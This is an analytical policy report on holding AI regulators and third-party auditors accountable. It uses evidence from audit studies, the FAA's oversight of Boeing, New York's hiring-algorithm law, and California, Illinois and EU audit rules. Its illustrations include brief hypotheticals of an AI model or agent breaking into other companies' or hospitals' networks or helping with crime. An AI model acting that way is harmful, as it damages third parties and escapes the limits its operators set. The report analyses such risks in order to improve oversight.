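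Unequal enforcement in Gujarat therefore mostly followed risk. By contrast, Chinese officials who charged upstream factories more even though they polluted less were following the metric, which was unrelated to the harm a factory did. The treatment of the former mayors' companies looks more like favouritism, since they had more deaths but no reported violations until someone died. In the study by He and colleagues, water monitors also had no significant effect on state-owned factories, perhaps because these have more bargaining power with local officials, but the sample of such factories was small.

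An overseer can't tell from the number of inspections whether a regulator inspects some developers more often because their models are riskier, but it can require the regulator to choose some models to test at random. Suppose these random tests find serious problems in 20 per cent of large developers' models and 5 per cent of start-ups' models. A regulator that inspects large developers four times as often is then probably responding to risk. If the tests find problems equally often in both groups, the regulator should have to explain why it inspects one group more. The overseer should also compare penalties for similar findings, as He and colleagues did with pollution fees.

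Random inspections take time that the regulator could have used better. If they do a third as much good as inspections the regulator chooses, as in Gujarat, making one inspection in five random reduces the total benefit by about 13 per cent. Knowing whether the regulator favours anyone seems worth that loss. A regulator with only half a dozen large developers to watch could inspect them all and choose at random which dangers to test for.

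### Judging an AI regulator by incident counts

A legislature might judge an AI regulator by the number of serious incidents each year, such as a model breaking into a network or helping someone commit a crime. The regulator would probably collect incident reports from developers and decide which incidents count as serious, so it would be in much the same position as a Chinese city that ran its own air monitors.

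The number of reported incidents could easily fall when safety got worse. A regulator could accept a developer's claim that an incident was minor, or make reporting so unpleasant that companies avoid it. A better regulator would look worse because it would find incidents that used to go unreported, just as Chinese companies looked worse when disclosure rules tightened in 2008. The number also depends on how much people use AI. If use doubles and incidents rise from 40 to 60, incidents per use fall by 25 per cent, although the total harm may have grown.

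Someone other than the regulator should therefore compile the figures, and that compiler should not be eligible for other contracts from the regulator. The overseer also needs a source of data that neither the regulator nor the developers control, like the satellites in China. When an AI agent breaks into another company's network, the victim has its own records of the attack. An overseer could ask hospitals, banks and security firms which incidents they had seen and check how many appear in the official count. This would be less useful for incidents inside a developer's own systems, which outsiders may never notice.

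Keeping some reports separate from punishment may also help. Companies had little reason to lie in the Chinese database of factory emissions used by He and colleagues, because the law does not allow officials to use it to punish polluters. Developers might likewise report near misses more honestly to a body that could not fine them. That body would have to publish enough about trends for the public to benefit, and the regulator would still need to investigate serious harm on its own.

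Fisman and Wang found that company and government records of accidents with three or more deaths agreed closely, and that the media never reported one that was missing from official sources. A count limited to events of that size would be harder to manipulate, but it would miss smaller failures that could serve as warnings. Any count would also give the regulator less reason to work on dangers the count left out, as happened with the pollutants on the Yangtze. A regulator judged only on hacking incidents would have little to gain from testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

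### Disasters too rare to count

Air monitors produce a new reading every hour, but an AI disaster might not happen for decades even under a bad regulator. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 per cent under a careful regulator and 3 per cent under a careless one. The careful regulator would then have a 95 per cent chance of finishing a five-year term without a disaster, and the careless one 86 per cent, so a clean five-year record is almost no evidence of good work. A clean record would have to last about 147 years to be 20 times as likely under the careful regulator as under the careless one. A disaster would be stronger evidence of carelessness, since it is about three times as likely during the careless regulator's term, but it could still be bad luck.

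The threat of dismissal also does little to make a regulator careful about rare events. In Fisman and Wang's model, if an unsafe company's yearly chance of an accident is one in 1,000 instead of one in ten, a regulator facing a career loss of $200,000 expects to lose only $400 by not inspecting it. An inspection costs $5,000, so the regulator never inspects. The career loss would have to exceed $2.5 million to make inspecting worthwhile, and few officials have that much to lose.

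An overseer can get evidence much sooner by re-testing models that the regulator has approved. Suppose it runs 200 randomly chosen tests a year, and the careful regulator's models fail 2 per cent of them (about 4) while the careless one's fail 6 per cent (about 12). That difference would usually be visible within a year. The regulator would then have a reason to look for dangers now, even if a disaster might not happen until after its head has retired.

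Test results would then become the new target, so the overseer would need to change the tests often and keep them secret from both the regulator and the developers. It should also compare the results with actual incidents, even if there are few, because a test that models pass shortly before they cause harm is measuring the wrong thing.

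## Outside scrutiny of public agencies

To re-test what a regulator has approved, an overseer needs the regulator's files and some way to make it respond to the results. Few overseers have both. In the United States, four kinds of body can call a public agency to account:

| Overseer | What it can force | Where its power stops |
|---|---|---|
| Audit office, such as a state comptroller | Access to the agency's records | It can publish recommendations but can't make the agency follow them |
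| Inspector general, who investigates a department from inside | The department's records, and documents from companies by subpoena | The department decides what to change, and prosecutors decide whether to charge anyone |
| Legislature | Testimony under oath, budget cuts, new laws | It needs a majority and usually the executive's signature |
| Court | Evidence in a lawsuit, an order to perform a legal duty, occasionally damages | It can act only if someone with the right to sue does so |

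Some of these overseers are easier to remove than others. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 federal inspectors general, including the Transportation Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. Voters elect New York's state comptroller, so he doesn't depend on the goodwill of the officials he audits.

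### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

That comptroller has carried out the most detailed outside check so far of an agency that enforces an AI law. The law, Local Law 144, covers software that scores or selects job applicants, and New York City has enforced it since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can impose fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

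The bias audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's rate divided by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.8. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, although this is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law.

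Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Under the department's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several needs no audit. When an employer has published no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law or is exempt, a problem that gave an early study, *Null Compliance* (2024), its name.

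### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper, though several may have come from one company.

The department had an enforcement workbook but didn't use it for these reviews. It also had an arrangement to get technical help from the city's technology office. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), it knew its staff had limited technical skills but didn't consistently ask for that help. These look like failures of competence rather than favours to employers.

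The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received very few. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75 per cent never reached the department. Misrouting can't be the whole explanation, because even four times as many complaints would still be few. Applicants who never received the required notice may not know that software rejected them, so the employers with the worst violations are the least likely to attract complaints.

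Better enforcement would still leave the public with weak audits. For *Auditing the Audits*, a study presented in June 2025, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every bias audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. Only about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies had published one, although nearly all use software to process applications.

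Auditors may use invented test data when there isn't enough real data, and 16 per cent of the reports relied on it. In some cases the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results could not show how the tool treats real people. One auditor declared whether tools had "passed", and the researchers found no tool that this auditor had failed.

Missing information about applicants was a more common problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has *s* selected applicants out of *n*, and *x* further applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere between

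s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose there are another 50 applicants whose sex nobody recorded. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If the tool selected all 50 women instead, the ratio would rise to 1.2. The published figure of 0.8 is therefore compatible with either serious discrimination against women or a preference for them.

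Under this extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share would have been 28 per cent. The researchers claim only that the audits often can't show whether the tools were biased.

The comptroller's staff compared documents with legal requirements and, like the department, did not rerun the hiring tools. An auditor who followed the rules but used random scores could have satisfied both the comptroller and the department. An overseer of AI safety agencies would need the power to obtain the underlying test data as well as the agency's files.

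### After the comptroller's audit

The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, have employers demonstrate their tools. A new mayor and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, then took over. Levine quickly began clearing a backlog of cases from the previous administration, according to *Mamdani Biz Regulator Sam Levine Isn’t Afraid To Take On Big Tech* (Lebowitz, 2026).

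By the autumn of 2026 the department had a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, and the mayor planned to add 71 posts to its staff of 450, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). The division could supply the expertise the comptroller had found lacking. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) reports that in October the department and two other city agencies announced that relying on an algorithm does not excuse a company from obeying the law. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how hiring tools affect employees.

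The audit probably did little to cause this burst of activity. The department became stricter about many things the comptroller had not examined, such as subscriptions, hotel fees and delivery workers' pay. DoorDash agreed to a $131.5 million settlement over delivery workers' pay. New leadership explains this wider strictness better than the audit does. WilmerHale's review of Levine's first ten months mentions Local Law 144, whose enforcement the comptroller audited, but describes no case under it, so it is not clear that the department has yet become better at enforcing that law.

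The comptroller's audits of how the city itself uses AI also suggest slow progress. In 2023 he found that New York lacked "an effective AI governance framework", City & State (2023) reported. An audit three and a half years later still found weaknesses, including the city's reliance on agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

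### Audited roads in Indonesia

One agency's history can't show whether outside audits generally work. The best experiments concern stolen money, which is easier to measure than lax enforcement. Olken (*Monitoring Corruption*, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages, each about to build a road with government funds. He told officials in randomly chosen villages that government auditors would definitely check their project. In the other villages, the chance of an audit was about 4 per cent.

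After the villages finished building, engineers dug samples out of the roads, surveyed local prices and wages, and estimated what each road had cost. On average, 24 per cent of reported spending was missing. The certainty of an audit reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points.

Officials in the audited villages still couldn't account for nearly 20 per cent of the money. The auditors reported problems in 90 per cent of these villages, but mostly procedural ones, such as a badly kept ledger or a missing receipt, which is suspicious but doesn't prove theft. But the paperwork was informative, because villages with better administrative scores from the auditors also had less money missing.

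Audits had more effect where the village head would soon face re-election. The auditors read their findings aloud at a public meeting, so a head who wanted to keep the job had more to lose. The auditors didn't check whom the project employed, and in audited villages relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on it. The average for all households was 30 per cent. Olken sees this as suggestive evidence that officials switched to nepotism as another way to profit, though the head may have hired relatives because they were workers the head could trust.

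Olken also tested oversight by ordinary villagers. Invitations raised attendance by about 40 per cent at the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but had little effect on the total missing. Villagers watched the wages they were owed, but each had little personal reason to check how much gravel went into the road. Anonymous comment forms reduced the losses only when schools handed them out, which kept village officials from steering the forms to their supporters. New York's reliance on complaints has a similar weakness, because a rejected applicant gains little from proving that a bias audit was incomplete.

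### Audits by lottery in Brazil

Brazil's federal government has used a public lottery since 2003 to choose which municipalities to audit. Ten to fifteen auditors spend one or two weeks in each, checking how it spent federal money. The results go online and to prosecutors. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent and made legal action 20 per cent more likely.

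In each later draw, the lottery selected some municipalities for their first audit and others that had already been through one. Only chance separated the two groups, so the researchers could compare them fairly. They estimate that a past audit saved an average municipality about 355,000 reais a year, out of 15 million in federal transfers. In places with a local AM radio station, each additional audited neighbouring municipality also reduced corruption by 7.5 per cent.

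Auditors measured the corruption, so Avis and colleagues tested whether mayors had just learned to hide it better, and found no evidence that they had. Using a model of mayors' choices, they attribute 72 per cent of the reduction to fear of legal and other consequences apart from losing an election. An audit office that could only embarrass officials would presumably have reduced corruption less.

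Audits may also work better when politicians cannot predict them. Avis and colleagues contrast their results with a study of Puerto Rico, where politicians could foresee the audits, and those released just before an election reduced corruption only briefly.

The Brazilian audits had no detectable effect on mismanagement, such as poor administration that nobody profited from. That is discouraging for anyone hoping to improve AI regulators by auditing them, since the failures in New York look more like mismanagement than corruption. Officials can stop stealing once it becomes risky, but they need training or help if they don't understand a hiring tool.

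### When audits make officials more cautious

Audits can push honest officials towards worse practices. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024) found that public bodies in Chile that had been audited held fewer auctions and bought more goods directly from suppliers they picked. This surprised the leaders of the national audit office, because the government had been promoting auctions for being open and competitive.

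Gerardino and colleagues compared public bodies just above and below the cut-offs that the audit office used to decide which ones to audit more often. After an audit, more contracts went to existing suppliers and small local firms, and there were signs that prices rose. Officials justified more than half of the extra direct purchases as emergencies.

The cause was the auditors' checklist, which had 53 possible checks for auctions but only four to seven for direct purchases. If an official has a 2 per cent chance of making a slip at each step, auditors who check five steps will find at least one slip 10 per cent of the time, and those who check 53 will do so 66 per cent of the time. In practice, auctions underwent more than twice as many checks as comparable direct purchases, and auditors found twice as many infractions in them. Formal punishment was fairly rare, but 73 per cent of the officials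 surveyed thought the overall consequences were at least as bad as losing 5 per cent of a year's income.

An AI regulator could easily react in the same way. Suppose it can approve a model either by running its own tests, which takes 50 documented steps, or by reading the developer's summary, which takes five. An audit office that counts errors per file would reward the regulator for reading summaries. The office should first ask whether the regulator had a good reason to choose the shorter procedure, and then count errors per step.

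### Having to explain inaction

An audit office's recommendations are usually not binding, but a law can require agencies to respond to them. In California, a state agency that has not carried out a recommendation from the State Auditor after a year must publicly explain why or say when it will. CBS News' *They didn't just ignore audit warnings* reports that agencies adopt about three quarters of the recommendations they receive, though elsewhere it puts the figure above 80 per cent. Legislators, who don't have to explain why they haven't acted on a recommendation, adopt only about a quarter of theirs.

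This comparison is only suggestive because agencies and legislators receive different kinds of recommendations. An agency may be able to comply by changing a form, while a legislator has to get a bill through two chambers and past the governor. The governor vetoed at least a dozen bills based on audits, and more than 60 others failed before reaching the governor. A better test would compare agencies' records before and after 2006, when the duty to explain began.

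Until 2022 the State Auditor also voluntarily published an annual list of every recommendation the legislature had not acted on, with the committee responsible for each. The office stopped after a new auditor took over, and says it did so to make better use of its resources. Members of both parties now say they want to tackle the backlog of more than 300 recommendations. Requiring legislators to explain their inaction too would take little effort and would show whether a duty to explain makes a difference.

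### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Outside scrutiny of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) led to a much larger reform, but only after two disasters. The FAA has to approve every new airliner design but lacks the staff to check everything itself, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of the work. At Boeing, a unit of about 1,500 people had this authority, while the FAA office that supervised them had a few dozen. Boeing paid the unit's members and managed their careers, although they were acting for the government.

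In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading had caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The Transportation Department's inspector general traced how the FAA had approved the aircraft. Early in the process the FAA kept most of the certification plans for itself, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 to Boeing. Boeing had also made MCAS much more powerful during development. FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key FAA engineers said they didn't.

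In February 2021 the inspector general reported that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. An overseer who checked only procedure would therefore have passed the FAA, even though the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that the arrangement did not make the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA independent enough. A House committee had already obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39 per cent of respondents perceived undue pressure. The FAA was not solely to blame, since Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS.

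In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to approve each company employee who acts for it and to give these employees government advisers they can contact directly. The law allows fines for managers who interfere with these employees' work, and it extends whistleblower protection to manufacturers' staff. Congress also ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture. The reviewers reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced managers' opportunities to retaliate but had not eliminated them.

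A month before that report, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. The failure was in production, but most of the 2020 reform dealt with design. The FAA's head conceded that the agency had been too hands-off, auditing paperwork when it should have done more inspections. In October 2024 the inspector general concluded that the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production was still not effective, and made 16 recommendations.

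The FAA has continued to delegate. In 2025 it renewed the authority of Boeing's unit for three years, and that September it let Boeing resume final safety sign-offs for some new aircraft, with the company and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. If Boeing's staff find far fewer defects in their weeks than the FAA's inspectors find in theirs, the FAA will have evidence of leniency without inspecting any aircraft twice.

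An AI regulator short of specialists may be tempted to delegate in the same way, and the developer's engineers could be the most capable people available for some tests. The FAA's experience suggests that, at a minimum, the regulator must keep enough experts to understand the work it delegates and must learn immediately when the developer changes a system already assessed.

### Why victims can rarely sue a regulator

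Families of people killed in an air crash can sue the manufacturer, but they would struggle to hold the FAA liable for approving the aircraft. People can sue the American government only where Congress allows it. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 permits many claims over federal employees' negligence but excludes those based on a "discretionary function".

In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court rejected a claim against the regulator that had approved a Boeing 707 on which more than 120 people died after a fire in the toilet. The victims' side argued that the regulator had approved the aircraft without checking that its waste bin could contain a fire. The Court regarded the regulator's decision to spot-check manufacturers' work instead of examining everything as a policy choice about how to use limited staff.

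*Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) showed where the protection ends. Kevan Berkovitz, a two-month-old baby, caught polio from an oral vaccine and was left severely paralysed. His family argued that federal officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the rules required, and had released a batch that didn't meet safety standards. The Court set out a test with two steps:

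1. Did the official have a choice? If a law, regulation or policy prescribed a specific course of action, the government isn't protected when the official fails to follow it.
2. If there was a choice, was it of a kind that involves considerations of public policy? Only then does the protection apply.

The family's lawsuit could continue because officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory rule.

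*United States v. Gaubert* (1991) made the second step easier for the government to satisfy. Thomas Gaubert, the main shareholder of a Texas savings bank, sought $100 million, alleging that federal supervisors had negligently taken part in running it. The Court held that even day-to-day decisions can be protected. If the rules give an official discretion, courts presume that the official's decision rests on policy. They ask whether the decision *could* involve policy considerations, not whether the official actually considered any.

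Suppose a federal AI regulator approves a model that later breaks into a hospital's network. If a regulation forbids approval until the evaluator's complete logs are on file, and an official approved the model without them, the hospital could overcome the government's immunity from suit. It would still have to show that a private party would be liable in similar circumstances and that having the logs on file would have prevented the attack. If the regulation only requires the official to consider whether the evidence is adequate, the claim would probably fail, however careless the official was.

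There are good arguments for immunity. Without it, judges would review an agency's choice of which companies to inspect after each disaster, already knowing which company turned out to be dangerous. A regulator that could be sued for approving a model, but not for delaying one, would have the same reason to exaggerate dangers as credit rating agencies had after 2010. Taxpayers would also have to cover the harm caused by companies that can't pay for it. Liability might also be a weak deterrent, because damages against the federal government normally come from a general Treasury fund, not from the agency's budget or the official's own money.

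One argument against immunity is that it can leave victims uncompensated. If the developer is bankrupt and the regulator immune, the hospital bears the loss, whereas the women with defective implants could at least claim from the private certifier. *Gaubert* can also protect an official who simply forgot to act, as long as someone can imagine a policy reason for the omission. Some courts have resisted this. In *Coulthurst v. United States* (2000), a federal appeals court allowed a prisoner's claim to proceed because an inspector might have skipped a check of gym equipment out of laziness.

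*Berkovitz* also gives agencies a reason to write vague rules, since only specific duties expose the government to lawsuits. A legislature can counter this by writing a few specific duties into the law, such as obtaining the evaluator's full logs and storing a copy of the model before approving it. Officials can comply with these duties without predicting a disaster, so enforcing them in court would not punish bad luck. Decisions about which dangers to study first, or how many models to test, could stay protected from lawsuits.

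Courts can also order an agency to act, but they rarely order it to enforce a rule against a particular company. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row wanted the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from executing people with drugs not approved for that purpose. The Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce. But a company can usually challenge a penalty or a refused approval. An AI regulator may therefore be sued within weeks if it blocks a release, but may never have to defend in court a decision to ignore a dangerous model.

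## What AI laws and proposals make auditors and agencies answer for

AI laws passed by December 2026 mostly regulate who may audit a developer and which conflicts of interest disqualify an auditor. They impose few consequences on an auditor who misses a danger, and even fewer on an agency that supervises auditors badly.

| Regime | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Who re-checks the audit | What the auditor can lose | Career limits | Who scrutinises the agency |
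|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed) | The developer | Nobody routinely, but the state may investigate complaints | Registration or designation, though no ground mentions a missed finding | No job talks with the client during an audit, and no auditing of work one handled for the client in the past 12 months | The legislature and the State Auditor |
| California's November 2026 recommendations | The developer pays, and the state might choose | State regulators would receive the findings | Its licence, for lack of independence or expertise | A general test of independence | The legislature and the State Auditor |
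| Illinois's SB 315 (signed, audits from 2028) | The developer | The Attorney General and the emergency management agency can read the report | It has no licence to lose | No shared financial interest with the developer | The General Assembly and the Auditor General |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, from a list of designated certifiers | The national authority, or the European Commission in doubtful cases | Its designation | No part in designing or selling such systems, and no conflicting consultancy | The Commission and the courts |
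| White House accord of September 2026 | No legal rule | No legal rule | No legal penalty | No legal rule | Nobody, since no agency enforces it |
| Great American AI Act (draft of June 2026) | The developer, from a list of licensed auditors | A federal centre reviews the results | Its licence | Conflict rules that the centre would write | Congress and its audit office |

Under all three sets of signed laws, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. None of those laws requires anyone to repeat a sample of an auditor's tests.

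### California's register and its designated auditors

Governor Newsom signed both California laws on 9 September 2026. The first (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) sets up a public register of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with California law. That includes checking whether a developer follows a safety plan the state requires. A test of whether a model can break into a hospital's network would probably count only if it were part of such a check.

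The auditor must give its client a signed report with the results, the supporting evidence and any important gaps in what the auditor was allowed to see. It must also keep its records for ten years. The law doesn't require anyone to send the report to the state or publish it. In the hospital case, an evaluator who deleted the six break-ins would violate the law if the test belonged to a covered audit. An evaluator who moved them to an appendix would still have reported them, so the state would have to argue that the evaluator had failed to use objective judgement.

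The state may investigate when someone reports a violation. It can then remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General, after giving the auditor a chance to fix the violation or contest the removal. Enforcement therefore relies on complaints, which were scarce under New York City's hiring-algorithm law. A developer has no reason to complain about a report that was too favorable, so the most likely complainants are the auditor's own staff, whom the law sensibly protects from retaliation.

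Licensed accountants follow their own profession's independence rules instead, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates them. So two auditors who made the same mistake could answer to different bodies, which might treat them differently.

The 12-month rule applies only to people who used to work for the developer. Earlier drafts also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars job talks only while the audit is under way. An evaluator could submit a lenient report and apply to the developer a few days later. The dropped ban was the more useful half of the rule, given how patent examiners favoured their future employers, although with so few developers it might have driven good evaluators away.

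SB 813 creates a second, voluntary tier. An auditor that shows expertise in assessing AI risks can become an independent verification organization (IVO). According to the law's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may accept market-rate fees from the developer it assesses, but not fees that depend on the result. The state must write procedures for suspending IVOs, taking into account broken standards, misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records, security lapses and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity or competence. Failing to catch a serious danger could count as evidence of incompetence, but only if the state chose to treat it that way.

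The state would also have trouble noticing if an IVO's audits repeatedly missed problems. Each IVO must report yearly to the state and the legislature on its methods, its funding and any changes to its application, but not on what its audits found or whether later events proved them wrong. Adding a one-page list of every audited model and any serious incident since its audit would let the state start building a track record for each IVO.

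Developers don't have to hire an IVO. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom signed an executive order that brought some deadlines forward, so the criteria for IVOs are due by 1 May 2027 and key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

SB 813 began as a very different bill. Its sponsor was Fathom, a non-profit that hoped to become a certifier itself. The bill's main attraction for developers was protection from lawsuits, which the legislature weakened in stages:

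| Version | Who sets the terms for certifiers | What a certificate or audit does in court | Can harm from an approved model cost the certifier its status? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The Attorney General | Defeats claims for injury and property damage, except over intentional misconduct | Yes |
| April 2025 amendments | The Attorney General | Creates a presumption that the developer took due care, which contrary evidence can overturn | Yes |
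| July 2026 amendments | A new state commission | Is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case | No express ground |
| Signed law | The Government Operations Agency | The same | No express ground |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives an example of the legal protection in the bill's first version. Suppose a company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the software's developer. A coalition of consumer and children's groups added that the developer would keep its protection even while the Attorney General was trying to remove the certifier.

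Such a shield would have made collusion much more tempting by making a certificate so valuable. If a developer expects to pay $200 million in damages over a model, a certificate that blocks every claim is worth $200 million to it. Even exposing every suppressed finding wouldn't deter a certifier with $100 million to lose from selling one, because the developer could offer more than that. If an audit only persuades courts to award a tenth less, it is worth $20 million to the developer, and exposing one suppressed finding in five is enough to deter the certifier.

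Supporters wanted strong protection because developers need a reason to volunteer for audits, but the final law gives them only a modest one. A law firm's guide on Mondaq (2026) says the exact meaning of "relevant to, but not conclusive of" is unclear, though the firm thinks courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The Consumer Attorneys of California made a similar argument when they opposed the bill, saying that courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards.

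The legislature also dropped the one rule that tied a certifier's status to results. The 2025 rule would have let the Attorney General revoke a certifier's designation if a model it certified caused significant harm. Careful certifiers would rarely have faced revocation through bad luck. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and one missed danger in twenty leads to significant harm. Over 100 audits, an honest certifier that runs forty attempts and misses 13 per cent of dangerous models would have about a 6 per cent chance of such a harm, compared with 39 per cent for one that certified everything without looking. Since revocation was optional, the Attorney General could have spared a certifier whose work was sound.

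The 2025 draft was weak in other ways. Applicants would have audited their own independence from the industry, and the Attorney General could not have changed their plans. But lawmakers could restore revocation for harm without restoring the shield.

### What California may do next

The experts Newsom appointed published their recommendations on 18 November 2026. They want ongoing independent assessment and state baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, Random Length News reports. They also recommend licensing auditors and revoking the licences of those that lack independence or technical expertise. According to CalMatters, they recommend considering whether state officials should assign evaluations to auditors.

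Assigning auditors to developers would be the biggest change. It would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, but the Gujarat researchers thought it worked only alongside adequate pay and backchecks. California's experts propose a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, and would spend it on CalCompute, a planned public computing service. Some of that money could pay for re-tests instead. If fees came to $30 million a year, a 10 per cent surcharge would raise $3 million, enough to repeat five to ten of the most limited audits at the cost Brundage and colleagues estimate. CalCompute could perhaps supply the computing power for the re-tests.

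Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but he doesn't mention auditors in the remarks CalMatters quotes.

California's legislature has backed away from compulsory audits before. An early version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have required annual audits and sent the results to the Attorney General. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists several other bills that originally required audits, and notes that none had become law with that requirement by July 2026.

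In a letter about AB 1405, industry groups said they wanted auditors with recognised credentials who face consequences for misconduct and negligence, and pointed out that almost no such profession exists. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the missing framework, not hostility to audits. That may be too generous to the industry, because TechNet, a trade association that signed the letter, also opposed SB 813, which would have supplied part of the framework. TechNet did argue that Ohio and Connecticut were working on similar schemes and that companies could face conflicting standards.

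### Illinois requires audits but has no licensed auditors

Illinois did the reverse of California and required audits before deciding who was fit to perform them. Earlier state laws relied on documents that developers wrote about themselves, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes independent verification as the significant new requirement. From 1 January 2028, frontier model developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit them annually.

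The auditor can see whatever it reasonably needs. Its report must cover how far the developer has complied with the law, any important departures and the reasons for them, the developer's internal controls, and the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report. The developer publishes a redacted summary and shares it with the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026).

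These audits mainly check procedure. Suppose a developer's safety plan requires ten attempts to break into a test network, and the developer runs all ten without a break-in. The auditor can truthfully report that the company followed its plan, even though ten attempts would miss the dangerous model in the earlier example 60 per cent of the time. But the law also requires the plan to explain how the developer sets its danger thresholds, so a conscientious auditor could question a weak explanation.

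Illinois law requires auditors to have shown competence and to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and bars them from sharing a financial interest with the developer. An opinion article in The Korea Times points out that the state has no licence, register or disciplinary board for these auditors. James and Chase Malackowski, who wrote it, founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they would benefit from a new profession. They also overstate how many evaluators the law excludes. They treat research relationships with developers as forbidden, but a joint research project isn't necessarily a shared financial interest.

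They expect a profession to develop around the new audits, as one did after Congress passed the securities laws of 1933 and 1934. That example is less reassuring than they suggest, because Congress did not create the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of public companies, until 2002, after Enron had collapsed.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. A developer that would lose $50 million by delaying a release has more to fear from a frank published summary than from the fine.

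### Certifiers and the AI Office in Europe

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, and for the general-purpose models that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic build. Certifiers have a role only under the high-risk rules.

Even for high-risk systems, the EU AI Act lets most providers assess their own systems. It requires an outside certifier for some biometric systems, if the provider has not fully applied European technical standards or none exist, and for AI in products that already need one, such as medical devices. The provider can normally choose any designated certifier. The certifier must be independent of the provider and its competitors, may not offer consultancy that conflicts with its work, and must carry liability insurance, as medical-device certifiers do.

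If a certifier fails in its duties, the national authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. The European Commission can investigate doubtful cases and act itself if the national authority doesn't. This helps guard against a country protecting its own certifiers, which was a danger with medical devices. But as with California's IVOs, nobody has to re-test a sample of what the certifiers approved.

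The rules on designating certifiers have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the original law, the rules for most high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for systems built into regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

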